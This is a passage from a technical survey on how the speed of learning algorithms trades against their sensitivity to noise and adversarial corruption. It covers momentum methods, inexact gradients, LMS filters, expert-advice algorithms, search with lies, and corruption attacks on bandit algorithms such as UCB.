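γ = (σ/m) √[(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)].

With m = 1 and ρ = 1 − h, this is the standard deviation of the smoothing rule. A faster setting always has a larger γ.

For quadratic functions, Van Scoy and Lessard propose a tuning of the heavy-ball method that they call Robust Heavy Ball. It sets α = (1 − ρ)²/m and β = ρ², which gives

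γ = (σ/m) √[(1 − ρ⁴)/(1 + ρ)⁴].

At its fastest setting, this is Polyak's method. The following figures come from the two formulas with κ = 100 and m = σ = 1.

| Method and setting | ρ | Steps per tenfold reduction | Long-run error γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, fastest | 0.980 | 115 | 0.100 |
| Robust Heavy Ball, same speed | 0.980 | 115 | 0.071 |
| Robust Heavy Ball, same long-run error | 0.961 | 58 | 0.100 |
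| Robust Heavy Ball, fastest | 0.818 | 11 | 0.225 |

Within each method, faster convergence brings more sensitivity to noise, but a faster method isn't always more sensitive than a slower one. At ρ = 0.97, Robust Heavy Ball converges faster than gradient descent can on these problems, and its long-run error of 0.087 is lower than that of gradient descent at its fastest setting. This contradicts reading (c) for random noise. Momentum has a reputation for amplifying noise mainly because people compare methods at their fastest settings.

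Van Scoy and Lessard tried about 20 million combinations of three parameters in a family of methods that includes gradient descent, the heavy-ball method and Nesterov's method. None beat Robust Heavy Ball on quadratic functions. They also designed methods for two broader classes of functions, where the optimum has no simple formula. These designs are usually very close to the best settings found, but in one case with κ = 2, changing a single parameter lowered the sensitivity from 0.221 to 0.168 at the same speed.

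When gradients are noisy, acceleration helps only in the early phase. In the long run, no method can make the mean squared error fall faster than 1/t after t noisy gradients, and ordinary gradient descent already achieves this rate if its step size shrinks like 1/t. A common compromise is to start with large steps and cut the step size in stages, either on a fixed schedule or when a statistical test detects that the error has levelled off. With smaller steps at the end, it also takes more last-minute corruption to move the estimate by a given amount. But if false gradients have displaced the estimate shortly before a cut, the smaller steps take longer to undo the damage.

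### How much noise acceleration must add

Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2019), in *Robustness of accelerated first-order algorithms for strongly convex optimization problems*, derived exact formulas for the long-run variance of the error on quadratic functions. They added noise directly to each new estimate and set both methods to their fastest. The variance of the heavy-ball method then exceeds that of gradient descent by a factor of

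(√κ + 1)⁴ / [8√κ(κ + 1)],

which is close to √κ/8 for large κ. At κ = 100, the heavy-ball method is about 9 times as fast and has 1.8 times the variance. At κ = 10,000, it is about 99 times as fast and has 13 times the variance. If the noise is in the gradients, the factors rise to about 5 and 50, because the heavy-ball method also takes larger steps.

Better tuning cannot remove this growth. For any pair of settings that keeps the accelerated rate, whether for the heavy-ball method or for Nesterov's, the variance is at least of order κ^1.5, compared with κ for gradient descent. (This assumes that the number of variables stays fixed as κ grows.)

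A more general limit comes from Mohammadi, Razaviyayn and Jovanović (2022), in *Tradeoffs between convergence rate and noise amplification for momentum-based accelerated optimization algorithms*. It covers every method that uses the last two estimates and keeps its parameters constant. Let the settling time be 1/(1 − ρ), which is proportional to the number of steps needed for a given accuracy. For noisy gradients,

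variance × settling time ≥ σ²/(4m²).

This is a nearly exact trade-off of type (b). With m = σ = 1, the floor on the product is 0.25. For κ = 100, the product in the flattest direction is 0.505 for gradient descent at its fastest. For Robust Heavy Ball, it is 0.2525 at that same speed and 0.278 at its own fastest. For a well-tuned method, halving the settling time therefore roughly doubles the variance, but a badly tuned method can get faster without increasing its variance. The limit doesn't apply to methods that change their parameters as they run, such as the shrinking step schedules above.

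Noise can enter the stored estimate as well as the feedback, through rounding and communication errors, and a slower method takes longer to remove it. In the smoothing rule, an error M in the stored estimate shrinks to (1 − h)^k M after k steps, and the displacements add up to M/h, which is 2M for h = 0.5 and 20M for h = 0.05. Mohammadi and colleagues prove this more generally. When the settling time is longer than that of the fastest gradient descent, further slowing can make the effect of gradient noise arbitrarily small, but the effect of noise in the estimates grows in proportion to the settling time.

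The ranking of methods also depends on how one measures error. The figures below use the 2019 formulas for a function f of two variables with curvatures 1 and 0.01 and unit noise in the estimates. The last column weights each squared error by the curvature in its direction, which gives twice the amount by which f exceeds its minimum.

| Method at its fastest | Variance of the estimate | Curvature-weighted error |
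|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 51 | 26 |
| Heavy-ball | 92 | 47 |
| Nesterov | 177 | 4.7 |

Nesterov's method has the largest variance and the smallest excess loss. Nearly all of its error lies in the flattest direction, where moving away from the minimum hardly changes f. Mohammadi and colleagues argue that excess loss therefore hides the harm done by acceleration. This harm matters if the learner needs the right parameters. If it only needs a low loss, as in most prediction problems, Nesterov's method is both faster and less affected by noise in this example.

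### False gradients from an adversary

An adversary can choose the sign and timing of their errors. Suppose they corrupt one gradient by M along the flattest direction, with m = 1 and κ = 100. In gradient descent at full speed, this immediately shifts the estimate by 0.020M, and the displacement takes another 150 steps to fall below 0.001M. In the heavy-ball method at full speed, the immediate shift is 0.033M. Momentum then repeats part of this move, so the displacement grows to 0.074M by the fifth estimate before falling below 0.001M at the 37th. As in the smoothing rule, the displacements sum to M in both methods.

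Suppose the adversary can change every gradient by up to c. For gradient descent, an error of size c displaces the estimate n steps later by at most αρⁿ⁻¹c. Summing over all n gives αc/(1 − ρ), which equals c/m. For Robust Heavy Ball, the limit for a single error is αnρⁿ⁻¹c, and the sum is αc/(1 − ρ)², which also equals c/m. The adversary can therefore push either method at most c/m from the minimum, at every speed setting. A constant error in the flattest direction pushes it exactly this far. So on quadratic functions, when each error is limited, the faster method is no easier to displace, even though it amplifies random noise more.

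This guarantee is useless when m is close to zero, and many problems do have directions with almost no curvature. Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov (2011), in *First-order methods of smooth convex optimization with inexact oracle*, studied functions with no lower limit on their curvature and asked how far f(x) stays above its minimum. In their model, the learner queries a point y and receives a value F and a gradient g that may both be wrong, subject to

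F + g·(x − y) ≤ f(x) ≤ F + g·(x − y) + (L/2)‖x − y‖² + δ for every x.

The true value and gradient of a smooth convex function satisfy this condition with δ = 0. In general, the reported value can be up to δ too low, and without constraints on x the gradient can be off by up to √(2δL). If δ = 0.0001 and L = 1, the gradient error can reach about 0.014. The errors can follow any pattern, so a guarantee in this model holds even if an adversary chooses them.

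For plain gradient descent, Devolder and colleagues prove that the average excess over k steps is at most LR²/(2k) + δ, where R is the initial distance from the minimum. As k grows, the first term shrinks and the method ends up about as accurate as its feedback. For Nesterov's fast method, the bound is of order 1/k² + kδ, so the contribution from feedback error grows with every step.

The extra factor k comes from the weights in the convergence proof. For plain descent, the proof adds k inequalities with equal weight, each containing an error δ. The errors total kδ, and dividing by k leaves δ. For the fast method, the proof gives the error in step i a weight of about i², because later steps build on the momentum from earlier ones. The weighted errors total about k³δ/3, and dividing by k² leaves kδ/3.

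With δ = 0.0001 and all constants set to one, the bounds are as follows.

| Steps k | Plain descent, 1/k + δ | Fast method, 1/k² + kδ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1001 | 0.0110 |
| 27 | 0.0371 | 0.0041 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0101 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.1000 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1.0000 |

The fast method is most accurate at 27 steps. Plain descent needs about 252 steps to reach the same accuracy, so stopping the fast method there saves about 90% of the work. Anyone who needs an error below 0.004 has to use a slower method, however much computing time is available. Choosing when to stop requires a reasonable estimate of δ.

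### Why fast methods must accumulate errors

Devolder and colleagues show that the growth is not a weakness of Nesterov's method or its proof. They apply methods for smooth functions to functions with kinks, such as |x|. Such a function has no finite L because its slope jumps, but its exact slopes still satisfy the condition above for any δ, provided L is of order 1/δ.

Suppose, then, that some method guarantees an error of order L/k^p + k^q δ on smooth functions. On a function with kinks, the guarantee becomes

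1/(δk^p) + k^q δ.

Since δ is only a device in the analysis here, one can pick the value that makes the two terms equal, δ = k^(−(p+q)/2). The total is then of order k^((q−p)/2). But no method that relies on slopes can guarantee an error below the order of 1/√k on all functions with kinks. Hence (q − p)/2 ≥ −1/2, or

q ≥ p − 1.

Plain descent has p = 1 and q = 0. A method with p = 2 must have q of at least 1, as Nesterov's does.

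This is a clear case of reading (b), because it covers every possible first-order method with a given rate. It concerns errors that occur at every step, so the total corruption grows like kδ. If the total is limited instead, then under the same weights an error δᵢ in step i adds about (i/k)²δᵢ to the fast method's bound, so early errors fade and errors near the end count almost in full. In plain descent, each error adds only δᵢ/k to the average excess.

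Mohammadi and colleagues mention earlier work in which both plain and accelerated methods keep their usual convergence rates if the errors vanish fast enough. By the weights above, the accelerated method's errors would have to fall faster than about 1/i³ to preserve its 1/k² rate, while plain descent only needs errors that fall faster than about 1/i. Such decay is realistic when the errors come from an auxiliary computation that can be run longer, but not when they come from an opponent.

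Devolder, Glineur and Nesterov later constructed intermediate methods that trade the rate of convergence against the rate at which errors accumulate (Dvurechensky, Gasnikov and Kamzolov, 2017). Their error is of order 1/k^p + k^(p−1)δ, with p anywhere between 1 and 2, so they lie exactly on the limit. In the example above, p = 1.5 gives a lowest error of 0.0018 after 173 steps. The fast method never gets that low, and plain descent needs about 600 steps to reach it. *Stochastic Intermediate Gradient Method for Convex Problems with Stochastic Inexact Oracle* (Dvurechensky and Gasnikov, 2016) extended the approach to gradients with both random and deterministic errors.

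### Changing one training example

So far the errors have been in the gradients. In machine learning, the gradients usually come from a fixed set of n training examples, and a corrupted example affects every step that uses it. Algorithmic stability measures this effect as the largest change in the loss on any new example that replacing one training example can cause. Replacing ten examples changes the loss by at most ten times that amount.

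Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, connected stability with speed. The expected excess loss on new data is at most the sum of two terms: the optimisation error, which is how far the algorithm still is from the best fit to its training data, and the stability term. Statistical theory sets a minimum for the excess loss that any method can guarantee from n examples, typically of order 1/√n for convex problems. So for any algorithm, after any number of steps,

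optimisation error + stability term ≥ constant/√n.

An algorithm whose optimisation error is far below 1/√n must therefore have a stability term of at least order 1/√n. For plain gradient descent on smooth convex losses, the optimisation error falls as 1/k while the stability term grows as k/n. For Nesterov's method on quadratic losses, the corresponding rates are 1/k² and k²/n.

With 10,000 examples and constants of one, both terms equal 0.01 for plain descent after 100 steps. Nesterov's method reaches the same values after 10 steps, but after 100 steps its stability term is 1, a hundred times that of plain descent. The two methods are equally stable when they are equally accurate on the training data. In this comparison, an algorithm's fragility depends on how closely it fits the training data, so a fast method stopped early is no more fragile than a slow one.

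Chen, Jin and Yu conjectured that the k²/n growth for quadratic losses also holds for other smooth convex losses, but Attia and Koren (2021) disproved this with examples in which the instability of Nesterov's method grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### Least mean squares and recursive least squares

Signal processing has two standard methods for estimating unknown weights from a stream of measurements, for instance to cancel an echo on a telephone line. The least mean squares filter (LMS) takes one gradient step on the latest squared prediction error. Recursive least squares (RLS) updates the exact least-squares fit to all measurements so far, and usually gets close to the right weights with far fewer measurements than LMS. When the unknown is a single constant, LMS is the smoothing rule with learning rate h, and RLS is the running average.

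Hassibi, Sayed and Kailath (1996), in *H∞ Optimality of the LMS Algorithm*, showed that the slower filter has the best possible guarantee against arbitrary disturbances. The proof is short for the smoothing rule. Let e be the true value minus the current estimate, and let v be the error in the next observation. The new error is e − h(e + v). Its square is e² − 2he(e + v) + h²(e + v)². Since h is at most 1, replacing h² by h can only increase this, and the result simplifies to

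(new e)² ≤ e² + h(v² − e²).

Adding up these inequalities over the whole run gives

sum of all e² ≤ (initial e)²/h + sum of all v².

If the learner starts at the right value, its total squared error therefore never exceeds the total squared corruption, whatever the pattern of corruption. No rule can guarantee a ratio below 1, because an adversary can always report exactly what the learner predicts, which makes every v equal to −e and the two sums equal.

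The running average has no such guarantee. Suppose the first 100 observations are all too high by 1 and the rest are correct, so the total squared corruption is 100. The average is too high by 1 until the false observations stop, and then by 100/n after n observations. Its total squared error is about 200, compared with about 81 for the smoothing rule with h = 0.05. Hardy's inequality, a classical result on running averages, shows that the total squared error is at most 4 times the total squared corruption, and some patterns come arbitrarily close to that limit.

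On clean data, the running average is much better. Its variance after n observations is σ²/n, which is below the smoothing rule's variance at h = 0.05 from the 40th observation on and continues to fall. The result that makes the faster learner look more vulnerable depends on adding up squared errors over time. If one observation is too high by M after 1,000 steps, it moves the running average by only M/1,000 and the smoothing rule by M/20. An adversary who cares about the estimate at one late moment would much rather face LMS. Within the LMS family, the guarantee is even better for larger learning rates, because they shrink the initial-error term.

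### Averaging the estimates

A learner can combine large steps with low noise by returning the average of its estimates instead of the latest one. Early work on noisy gradients recommended steps that shrink like 1/t, but Mohammadi and colleagues note that larger steps combined with averaging are more robust.

The smoothing rule shows why. Each step changes the estimate by h(y − x). Adding up n steps and rearranging gives

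average of the estimates = average of the observations − (last estimate − first estimate)/(hn).

The last term shrinks like 1/n, so the average of the estimates has almost the same random error as the average of the observations, σ/√n, whatever the learning rate. A larger h only makes the effect of the starting point fade sooner. If the learner starts 10σ from the truth and takes 1,000 steps, the starting point contributes an error of 0.02σ for h = 0.5 and 0.2σ for h = 0.05, compared with random noise of about 0.03σ. With averaging, the faster setting is better on clean data and no more sensitive to noise. Averaging can also prevent accelerated methods from accumulating gradient noise, according to work that Mohammadi and colleagues cite. Momentum can serve a similar purpose when some workers in a distributed system send false gradients.

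Averaging also helps against an adversary with a fixed budget. A budget of C can shift the latest estimate by up to hC, but it can shift the average of n estimates by at most C/n, the same limit as for a plain average of the observations. For C = 10, n = 1,000 and h = 0.5, the limits are 5 for the latest estimate and 0.01 for the average.

But averaging does not remove errors that always have the same sign. Random errors cancel because their signs differ, but if every observation is too high by b, every estimate approaches a value that is too high by b, and so does their average.

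If only a minority of the observations are false, the rule can reduce the bias by applying Huber's cap to each step, so that y − x counts as at most 1.345σ in either direction. With a small learning rate, this limits the bias about as well as Huber's estimator does on a fixed sample, but it slows early learning. If a learner with h = 0.05 begins 100σ from the truth, the ordinary rule brings it within 1σ in about 90 steps. The capped rule takes nearly 1,500 steps because it moves the learner by at most 0.067σ each time.

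## Learning from expert advice: how fast wrong hypotheses are discarded

A learner that chooses from a finite list of hypotheses can learn very fast by permanently ruling some of them out, but one false observation may rule out the right one. Theorists study this in a setting called prediction with expert advice. In each round, N experts each predict yes or no, the learner makes its own prediction from theirs, and a label then gives the right answer. The experts can be people, programs or simple rules. The learner sees how every expert did, so it has full feedback.

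Suppose there are 1,024 experts and one of them is always right. The Halving algorithm follows the majority of the experts who have never been wrong. Whenever it makes a mistake, at least half of those experts were wrong too, and it discards them. After ten mistakes, only the expert who is always right can be left, so the algorithm never makes an eleventh. For some pools of this size, no deterministic learner can guarantee fewer than ten mistakes.

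Halving tolerates no false labels, even after a million rounds of true ones. If one label is false, the right expert appears to err, so Halving drops that expert, and no number of true labels can bring it back. The learner then follows experts who are sometimes wrong, until all of them have erred and none are left.

A simple repair is to start again with all 1,024 experts whenever the pool is empty. The pool can empty only if a false label has made the right expert appear wrong since the last restart, and the learner makes at most 11 mistakes between restarts. With m false labels, it therefore makes at most 10 + 11m mistakes. The limit on clean data is still ten, so the repair doesn't weaken the original speed guarantee, but each false label raises the limit by 11.

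### Lowering weights instead of discarding experts

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992) proposed a more gradual method in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*. Every expert starts with a weight of 1, and the learner predicts whichever answer has the larger total weight. When the learner is wrong, it multiplies the weight of each expert who was also wrong by a fixed number b between 0 and 1. Halving is the special case b = 0.

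The bound on mistakes follows from the total weight, which starts at N. When the learner errs, at least half of the weight was on the wrong answer, so the total falls to at most (1 + b)/2 of its previous value. If the best expert appears to err m times, its own weight is still at least b^m, and the total can't be lower than that. After M mistakes by the learner,

b^m ≤ N [(1 + b)/2]^M,

which gives

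M ≤ (ln N + m ln(1/b)) / ln(2/(1 + b)).

If the best expert is always right, its apparent mistakes are exactly the false labels. For 1,024 experts, the bounds are as follows.

| Method | Bound on mistakes | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving with restarts | 10 + 11m | 21 | 120 | 1,110 | 11,010 |
| Weighted Majority, b = 0.1 | 11.6 + 3.9m | 15 | 50 | 397 | 3,863 |
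| Weighted Majority, b = 0.5 | 24.1 + 2.4m | 27 | 48 | 265 | 2,434 |
| Weighted Majority, b = 0.9 | 135 + 2.1m | 137 | 156 | 341 | 2,189 |

A lower b gives a lower mistake bound on clean labels, but each false label raises the bound by more. Among the three values of b, 0.1 has the lowest bound up to m = 8, 0.5 from 9 to 312, and 0.9 beyond that. These are upper bounds on mistakes, so the order may differ on an actual sequence of labels.

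The number of extra mistakes per false label can't go much below the figure in the last row. Littlestone and Warmuth prove that m false labels can force at least 2m extra mistakes on any deterministic learner, fast or slow. The adversary waits until two experts who fit all the labels so far disagree on some question, then asks that question 2m + 1 times and contradicts the learner every time. One of the two answers must appear on the majority of these labels, so at most m labels conflict with the expert who gives it.

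Both the bound and the limit count mistakes against the labels the learner receives. When a label is false, a learner who disagrees with it is counted as wrong but was right, while a learner who agrees with it is wrong but keeps the same weights. If we count mistakes against the true answers instead, each false label therefore adds one fewer mistake than the table shows, or about 1.4 mistakes for b = 0.5.

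Littlestone and Warmuth also studied a version that stops lowering an expert's weight once it falls below a fixed share of the average. They wanted to follow a target that changes over time, but this floor also helps after a burst of false labels, because it keeps the right expert's weight from falling too far below the average. With b = 0.5 and a floor at a tenth of the average weight, the learner makes at most 44 mistakes after the burst ends, however long it lasted. With clean labels, the floor raises the bound from 24 mistakes to 31.

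### Searching with false answers

Raising b from 0.1 to 0.9 makes Weighted Majority more tolerant of false feedback, but it also raises the bound on clean data from 11.6 to 135. A similar problem shows that tolerance can require a much smaller increase. The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between one and a million if the person answering may lie once or twice. If all answers are true, 20 questions are enough, because each can halve the remaining range. Like Halving, this strategy fails after one false answer.

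Asking every question three times and taking the majority answer would protect against one lie but take 60 questions. The best strategy needs only 25, according to *Searching games with errors* (Pelc, 2002), a survey of such problems. It needs 29 questions for two lies, 33 for three and 36 for four. For e lies, where e is at least nine, it needs 3e + 26.

A counting argument explains the first of these figures. If at most one of n answers is false, there are n + 1 possibilities for which one it is, including none. Each combination of a secret number and a possible lie has to produce its own sequence of answers, and there are only 2^n sequences. So

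1,000,000 × (n + 1) ≤ 2^n.

For n = 24, the left side is 25 million and the right side is about 17 million. For n = 25, they are 26 million and about 34 million. To reach this limit, the questioner rules out a number only when more answers contradict it than there can be lies, and chooses questions that split the remaining possibilities as evenly as possible.

Tolerating lies doesn't have to delay the first correct guess. Suppose the number is one of 2^20, slightly more than a million, and at most two answers are lies. In one of the best strategies, the questioner first asks for the number's 20 binary digits, as someone who trusts every answer might. The questioner then asks nine more questions, all chosen at once based on the first 20 answers. If nobody lies, the questioner has the right number after 20 questions and needs the other nine only to confirm it.

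The survey also covers games in which the number of allowed lies grows with the number of questions. If fewer than a third of all answers may be false, the number of questions needed grows logarithmically with the size of the range. If a third or more may be false, no strategy works for a range of five or more numbers. When the limit applies at every point in the game and not just at the end, search is possible as long as the allowed share of lies is below half. The first answers then have to be true, so the liar can't concentrate his lies at the start.

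The counting argument also leads to better weights for experts. If the learner knows a limit on m, it can weight each expert by the number of ways that expert could still make mistakes without exceeding the limit. These weights are sums of binomial coefficients, and Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues (1996) show that they give a better worst-case bound than powers of b. With 1,024 experts, the bound is 10 mistakes for m = 0, 13 for m = 1 and 40 for m = 10. Some of the extra mistakes in the table above therefore come from the form of the weights in Weighted Majority.

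### Random losses and a corruption budget

In most applications no expert is always right. Instead, each expert has a loss between 0 and 1 in every round, drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and the best expert's average loss is lower than any other's by at least a gap Δ. The usual algorithm for this problem is Hedge. It chooses expert i with a probability proportional to

exp(−ηₜLᵢ),

where Lᵢ is the expert's total loss so far and ηₜ is the learning rate. With a constant rate η, a loss of 1 multiplies an expert's weight by e^(−η), which plays the part of b in Weighted Majority.

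Choosing at random also reduces the number of mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth tuned a randomised version of Weighted Majority to bring its long-run mistake rate as close as they liked to that of the best expert. The deterministic version only gets close to twice that rate.

Amir, Attias and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice*, studied Hedge with the decreasing rate ηₜ = √(log N / t). Their adversary sees the true losses and the learner's past choices, and then changes the losses the learner observes. The corruption budget C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any expert's loss. The learner knows neither C nor Δ. Counting regret on the true average losses, they prove an upper bound of order

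log N / Δ + C.

Both terms are unavoidable. The first is the lowest regret any algorithm can guarantee on clean data. To show that the second is unavoidable, Amir and colleagues consider two experts, one with average loss 0 and the other with average loss 1, assigned at random. An adversary reports zero loss for both in the first C rounds. The learner can only guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 on average.

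For 1,024 experts and a gap of 0.1, the clean term is about 69, ignoring constants. A corruption budget C of 1,000 raises the total to about 1,069. The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds T, so regret per round goes to zero as long as C grows more slowly than T. The lower bound of order C applies to every algorithm, so learning more slowly on clean data can't improve the order of an algorithm's tolerance to corruption.

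This also means that this problem has no ceiling like the one in *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search*, where corruption of twice the clean regret can force linear regret. Here, twice the clean regret is about 139, and that much corruption would add roughly the same amount of regret.

### Why full feedback keeps the cost down

With two experts, an adversary with budget C can put the better one at most 2C behind in total loss by raising its losses and lowering the other's. After that, the true losses reduce this deficit by the gap Δ per round on average, whichever expert the learner follows. The better expert therefore catches up after about 2C/Δ rounds. The learner loses at most Δ extra in each of those rounds, so the delay adds about 2C to its total loss. A smaller gap lengthens the recovery but reduces the extra loss from each wrong choice in the same proportion.

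In a bandit problem, a learner who has stopped choosing the better action gets no new evidence in its favour.

When the learner knows the gap, a short proof covers any number of experts. It uses a constant learning rate η and has four steps:

1. On the losses it observes, Hedge's regret is at most ln N / η plus η times a second sum. This sum adds up the squared difference in loss between each expert and the best one, weighted by the probability of choosing that expert.
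2. The squared difference is at most 1, and it is 0 for the best expert. The second sum is therefore at most the expected number of wrong choices. Each wrong choice costs at least Δ, so this number is at most R/Δ, where R is the true regret.
3. Corruption can make the observed regret differ from the true regret by at most 2C.
4. Together, these give R ≤ ln N / η + 2C + (η/Δ)R. With η = Δ/2, the last term is R/2, and the result is R ≤ 4 ln N / Δ + 4C.

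Corruption affects only step 3 of this argument, where it adds a term. The first two steps hold for any sequence of losses, corrupted or not. For the example above, the regret bound is about 4,277. Choosing an expert with a gap of 0.1 in all one million rounds would give a regret of 100,000. The proof for the decreasing learning rate follows the same plan but has much larger constants.

The effect of the learning rate itself is easy to compute for two experts if one ignores chance variation. Suppose false losses have put the better expert D behind before the first true round. Summing the cost of wrong choices over all later rounds gives a regret of about

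(1/η) ln(1 + e^(ηD)).

| Learning rate η | Regret, clean | Regret, D = 10 | Added by corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69.3 | 74.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 13.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 10.0 | 9.3 |

Corruption adds more regret at faster settings, as expected under reading (a), but the added regret is always between D/2 and D. Total regret is much lower at the faster settings, even with the false losses.

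A very high learning rate has a different weakness, because the learner always follows the current leader and an adversary who controls every loss can make that leader fail each time. Hedge with the decreasing rate keeps its regret to order √(T log N) even against such an adversary.

### Counting regret on the corrupted losses

Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, reanalysed Hedge with a decreasing learning rate, but measured regret on the corrupted losses. He considers this the right measure when the experts' predictions are corrupted, because the learner then actually incurs those losses.

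Ito's upper bound is of order

log N / Δ + √(C log N / Δ),

and he proves a lower bound of the same order for all algorithms, as long as this is below √(T log N). In the example, the two terms are about 69 and 263.

The attack behind the lower bound makes the best expert harder to recognise without making it look bad. In the example, the adversary spends about 740 of his budget of 1,000 to narrow the gap from 0.1 to about 0.026 for the first 10,000 rounds. Telling 1,024 experts apart with this gap takes about 10,000 rounds, and the learner loses about 263 over those rounds.

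Ito's bound is R + √(CR), where R = log N / Δ is the regret term without corruption and C is the amount of corruption. With fewer experts or a larger gap, R is smaller, so the learner both learns faster and loses less to a given amount of corruption. This compares easier problems with harder ones, not two algorithms on the same problem.

### A version that gives early losses more weight

A small change to Hedge removes much of its tolerance. In the version above, the current learning rate multiplies the whole sum of past losses, so all of them count equally. Another common version, which follows from online mirror descent, multiplies each loss by the learning rate of the round in which it arrived. The two versions are identical when the learning rate is constant, but when it decreases, the second version permanently gives early losses more weight than later ones.

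Amir and colleagues prove that on clean data the regret of the mirror-descent version is also independent of the number of rounds, and within logarithmic factors of the best possible. In their simulations with two experts, it did better than the standard version when nothing was corrupted, but much worse once the adversary falsified the first rounds.

Suppose the adversary makes the better of two experts look as bad as possible and the other as good as possible for the first C rounds. In the standard version, the better expert catches up by about round C(1 + 1/Δ), ignoring chance variation. In the mirror-descent version, with a learning rate that shrinks like 1/√t, the first C losses have a combined weight proportional to √C, and the later losses don't outweigh them until about round C(1 + 1/Δ)². For C = 100 and Δ = 0.1, the standard version takes 1,100 rounds and has a regret of about 110,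 while the mirror-descent version takes 12,100 rounds and has a regret of about 1,210. Amir and colleagues prove that without useful prior bounds on C and Δ, the mirror-descent version can have a regret of order C/Δ, or one that grows exponentially in √C.

The version that was faster in the clean simulations is the more fragile of the two, as reading (c) predicts. But the standard version already has the best possible order of regret on clean data, so the faster one can improve only the constant.

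## Bandits: why less exploration makes corruption cheaper

With full feedback, false losses can't hide the best expert for long. But under bandit feedback, an adversary who wants to hide the better action only has to corrupt the rounds when the learner tries it. A fast learner stops trying an action soon after it starts to look bad, so the adversary needs to corrupt only a few rounds.

### Two worlds that look the same

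Suppose there are two actions and two possible worlds. Action 1 has the same average reward in both. Action 2 is worse than action 1 by a gap g in world A and better by g in world B. Nobody corrupts the feedback in world A. In world B, an adversary sees each choice and lowers the reward by 2g whenever the learner picks action 2.

The learner now receives the same kind of data in both worlds, so it behaves in the same way in both. The cost of the deception follows in three steps:

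1. In world A, each try of action 2 loses g. A learner with clean regret R therefore tries action 2 about R/g times on average.
2. It tries action 2 equally often in world B. The adversary pays 2g each time, which comes to 2R in total.
3. In all other rounds the learner picks action 1, which loses g per round in world B. Its regret there is gT − R over T rounds, which is linear if R is sublinear.

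Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, when rewards are normal with a variance of 1, any algorithm that does reasonably well at every gap g must have a clean regret of at least about 2 ln T / g for large T. With a million rounds and a gap of 0.1, this limit is about 276. Fan and Glynn (2021), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, call algorithms that reach it "optimized".

| Clean regret R | Tries of action 2 | Corruption needed, 2R | Regret in world B |
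|---|---|---|---|
| 276 (optimum) | 2,763 | 552 | 99,724 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 99,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 90,000 |

Against the optimized learner, the adversary alters fewer than 0.3% of the rewards, by 0.2 each.

These budgets are averages. The number of tries varies from run to run, so an adversary with a hard limit needs that limit to be above the average. The number of tries exceeds twice its average at most half the time, so a limit of 4R is enough in at least half of all runs. Bogunovic and colleagues avoid the need for a larger limit by assuming a stronger guarantee on clean data. If an algorithm keeps its clean regret below R with probability 1 − δ, and R is at most T/16, then an adversary with a budget of exactly 2R can force linear regret with at least that probability.

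The argument also works for yes-or-no rewards, where the adversary cannot subtract 0.2 from each reward. If action 2 succeeds 60% of the time, the adversary can make it appear to succeed 40% of the time by turning each success into a failure with probability 1/3. This again lowers the reward by an average of 0.2 per try.

This is the simplest case of reading (b). It also implies that an algorithm that withstands every corruption of size C must have clean regret of more than about C/2. The adversary must be able to see or predict the learner's action. If the learner chooses at random and the adversary must commit first, this deception needs a budget of order T, which is why several defences rely on randomness. Lykouris and colleagues prove a much milder lower bound for this weaker adversary. If an algorithm has logarithmic clean regret, corruption of order √T can force regret of order √T,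 but they do not show that it can force linear regret.

### What a slower learner gains

The simplest way to explore more is to try each action n times and then stay with the one that has the higher average. Ignoring chance variation, this explore-first learner has a clean regret of ng. To mislead it, an adversary has to lower the better action's total over its n tries by ng, so the learner's tolerance equals its clean regret. Both are 1,000 for n = 10,000 and 10,000 for n = 100,000. This learner's tolerance rises in proportion to its exploration, as reading (a) claims, and is half the ceiling of 2R.

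But a slow learner with a high ceiling isn't necessarily robust, because exploration increases tolerance to corruption only if the learner uses what it observes. Suppose a platform uses an optimized algorithm to choose which of two restaurants to recommend each evening. A contract requires it to recommend the second one every tenth evening, and it discards the ratings from those evenings. If the second restaurant is worse, the contract raises clean regret over a million evenings from about 276 to more than 10,000. An adversary doesn't need to corrupt the discarded ratings, so the platform is as easy to mislead as before.

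Even well-used exploration is no help when a fixed share of the observations is false and the gap is small. Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023), in *CRIMED*, studied bandits in which an arbitrary value replaces each observation with probability ε. For normal rewards with a variance of 1, two actions become impossible to tell apart if their averages differ by less than

2Φ⁻¹(1 / (2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For ε = 10%, this is 0.28. A gap of 0.1 disappears once about 3.8% of the observations are false, however often the learner tries both actions. At larger gaps, Agrawal and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret that still grows like log T, but with a larger constant than on clean data.

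### Cheaper attacks on UCB and arm elimination

The budget of 2R is enough against any learner with clean regret R, but an adversary who knows the algorithm can often spend far less. The best-known bandit algorithm, UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each action an index and picks the action with the highest one. For normal rewards with a variance of 1, the index after n tries of an action is roughly

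average reward + √(2 ln T / n).

The second term lets the learner return to actions it has rarely tried. If action 2 seems worse than action 1 by h, UCB tries it until this term falls to h, which takes 2 ln T / h² tries.

In the two-world argument, action 2 seemed worse by exactly g. The adversary can instead make it seem worse by some larger h. He then pays g + h per try, and his total is

(g + h) × 2 ln T / h².

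For g = 0.1 and a million rounds, the total corruption needed is 552 at h = 0.1 but only about 30 at h = 1. At h = 5.26, corrupting one try is enough. If the adversary lowers the first reward of action 2 by about 5.4, action 2's index stays below that of action 1 for the rest of the run, ignoring chance variation. One large change requires less total corruption than many small ones because UCB stops trying an action sooner when its observed rewards are much lower.

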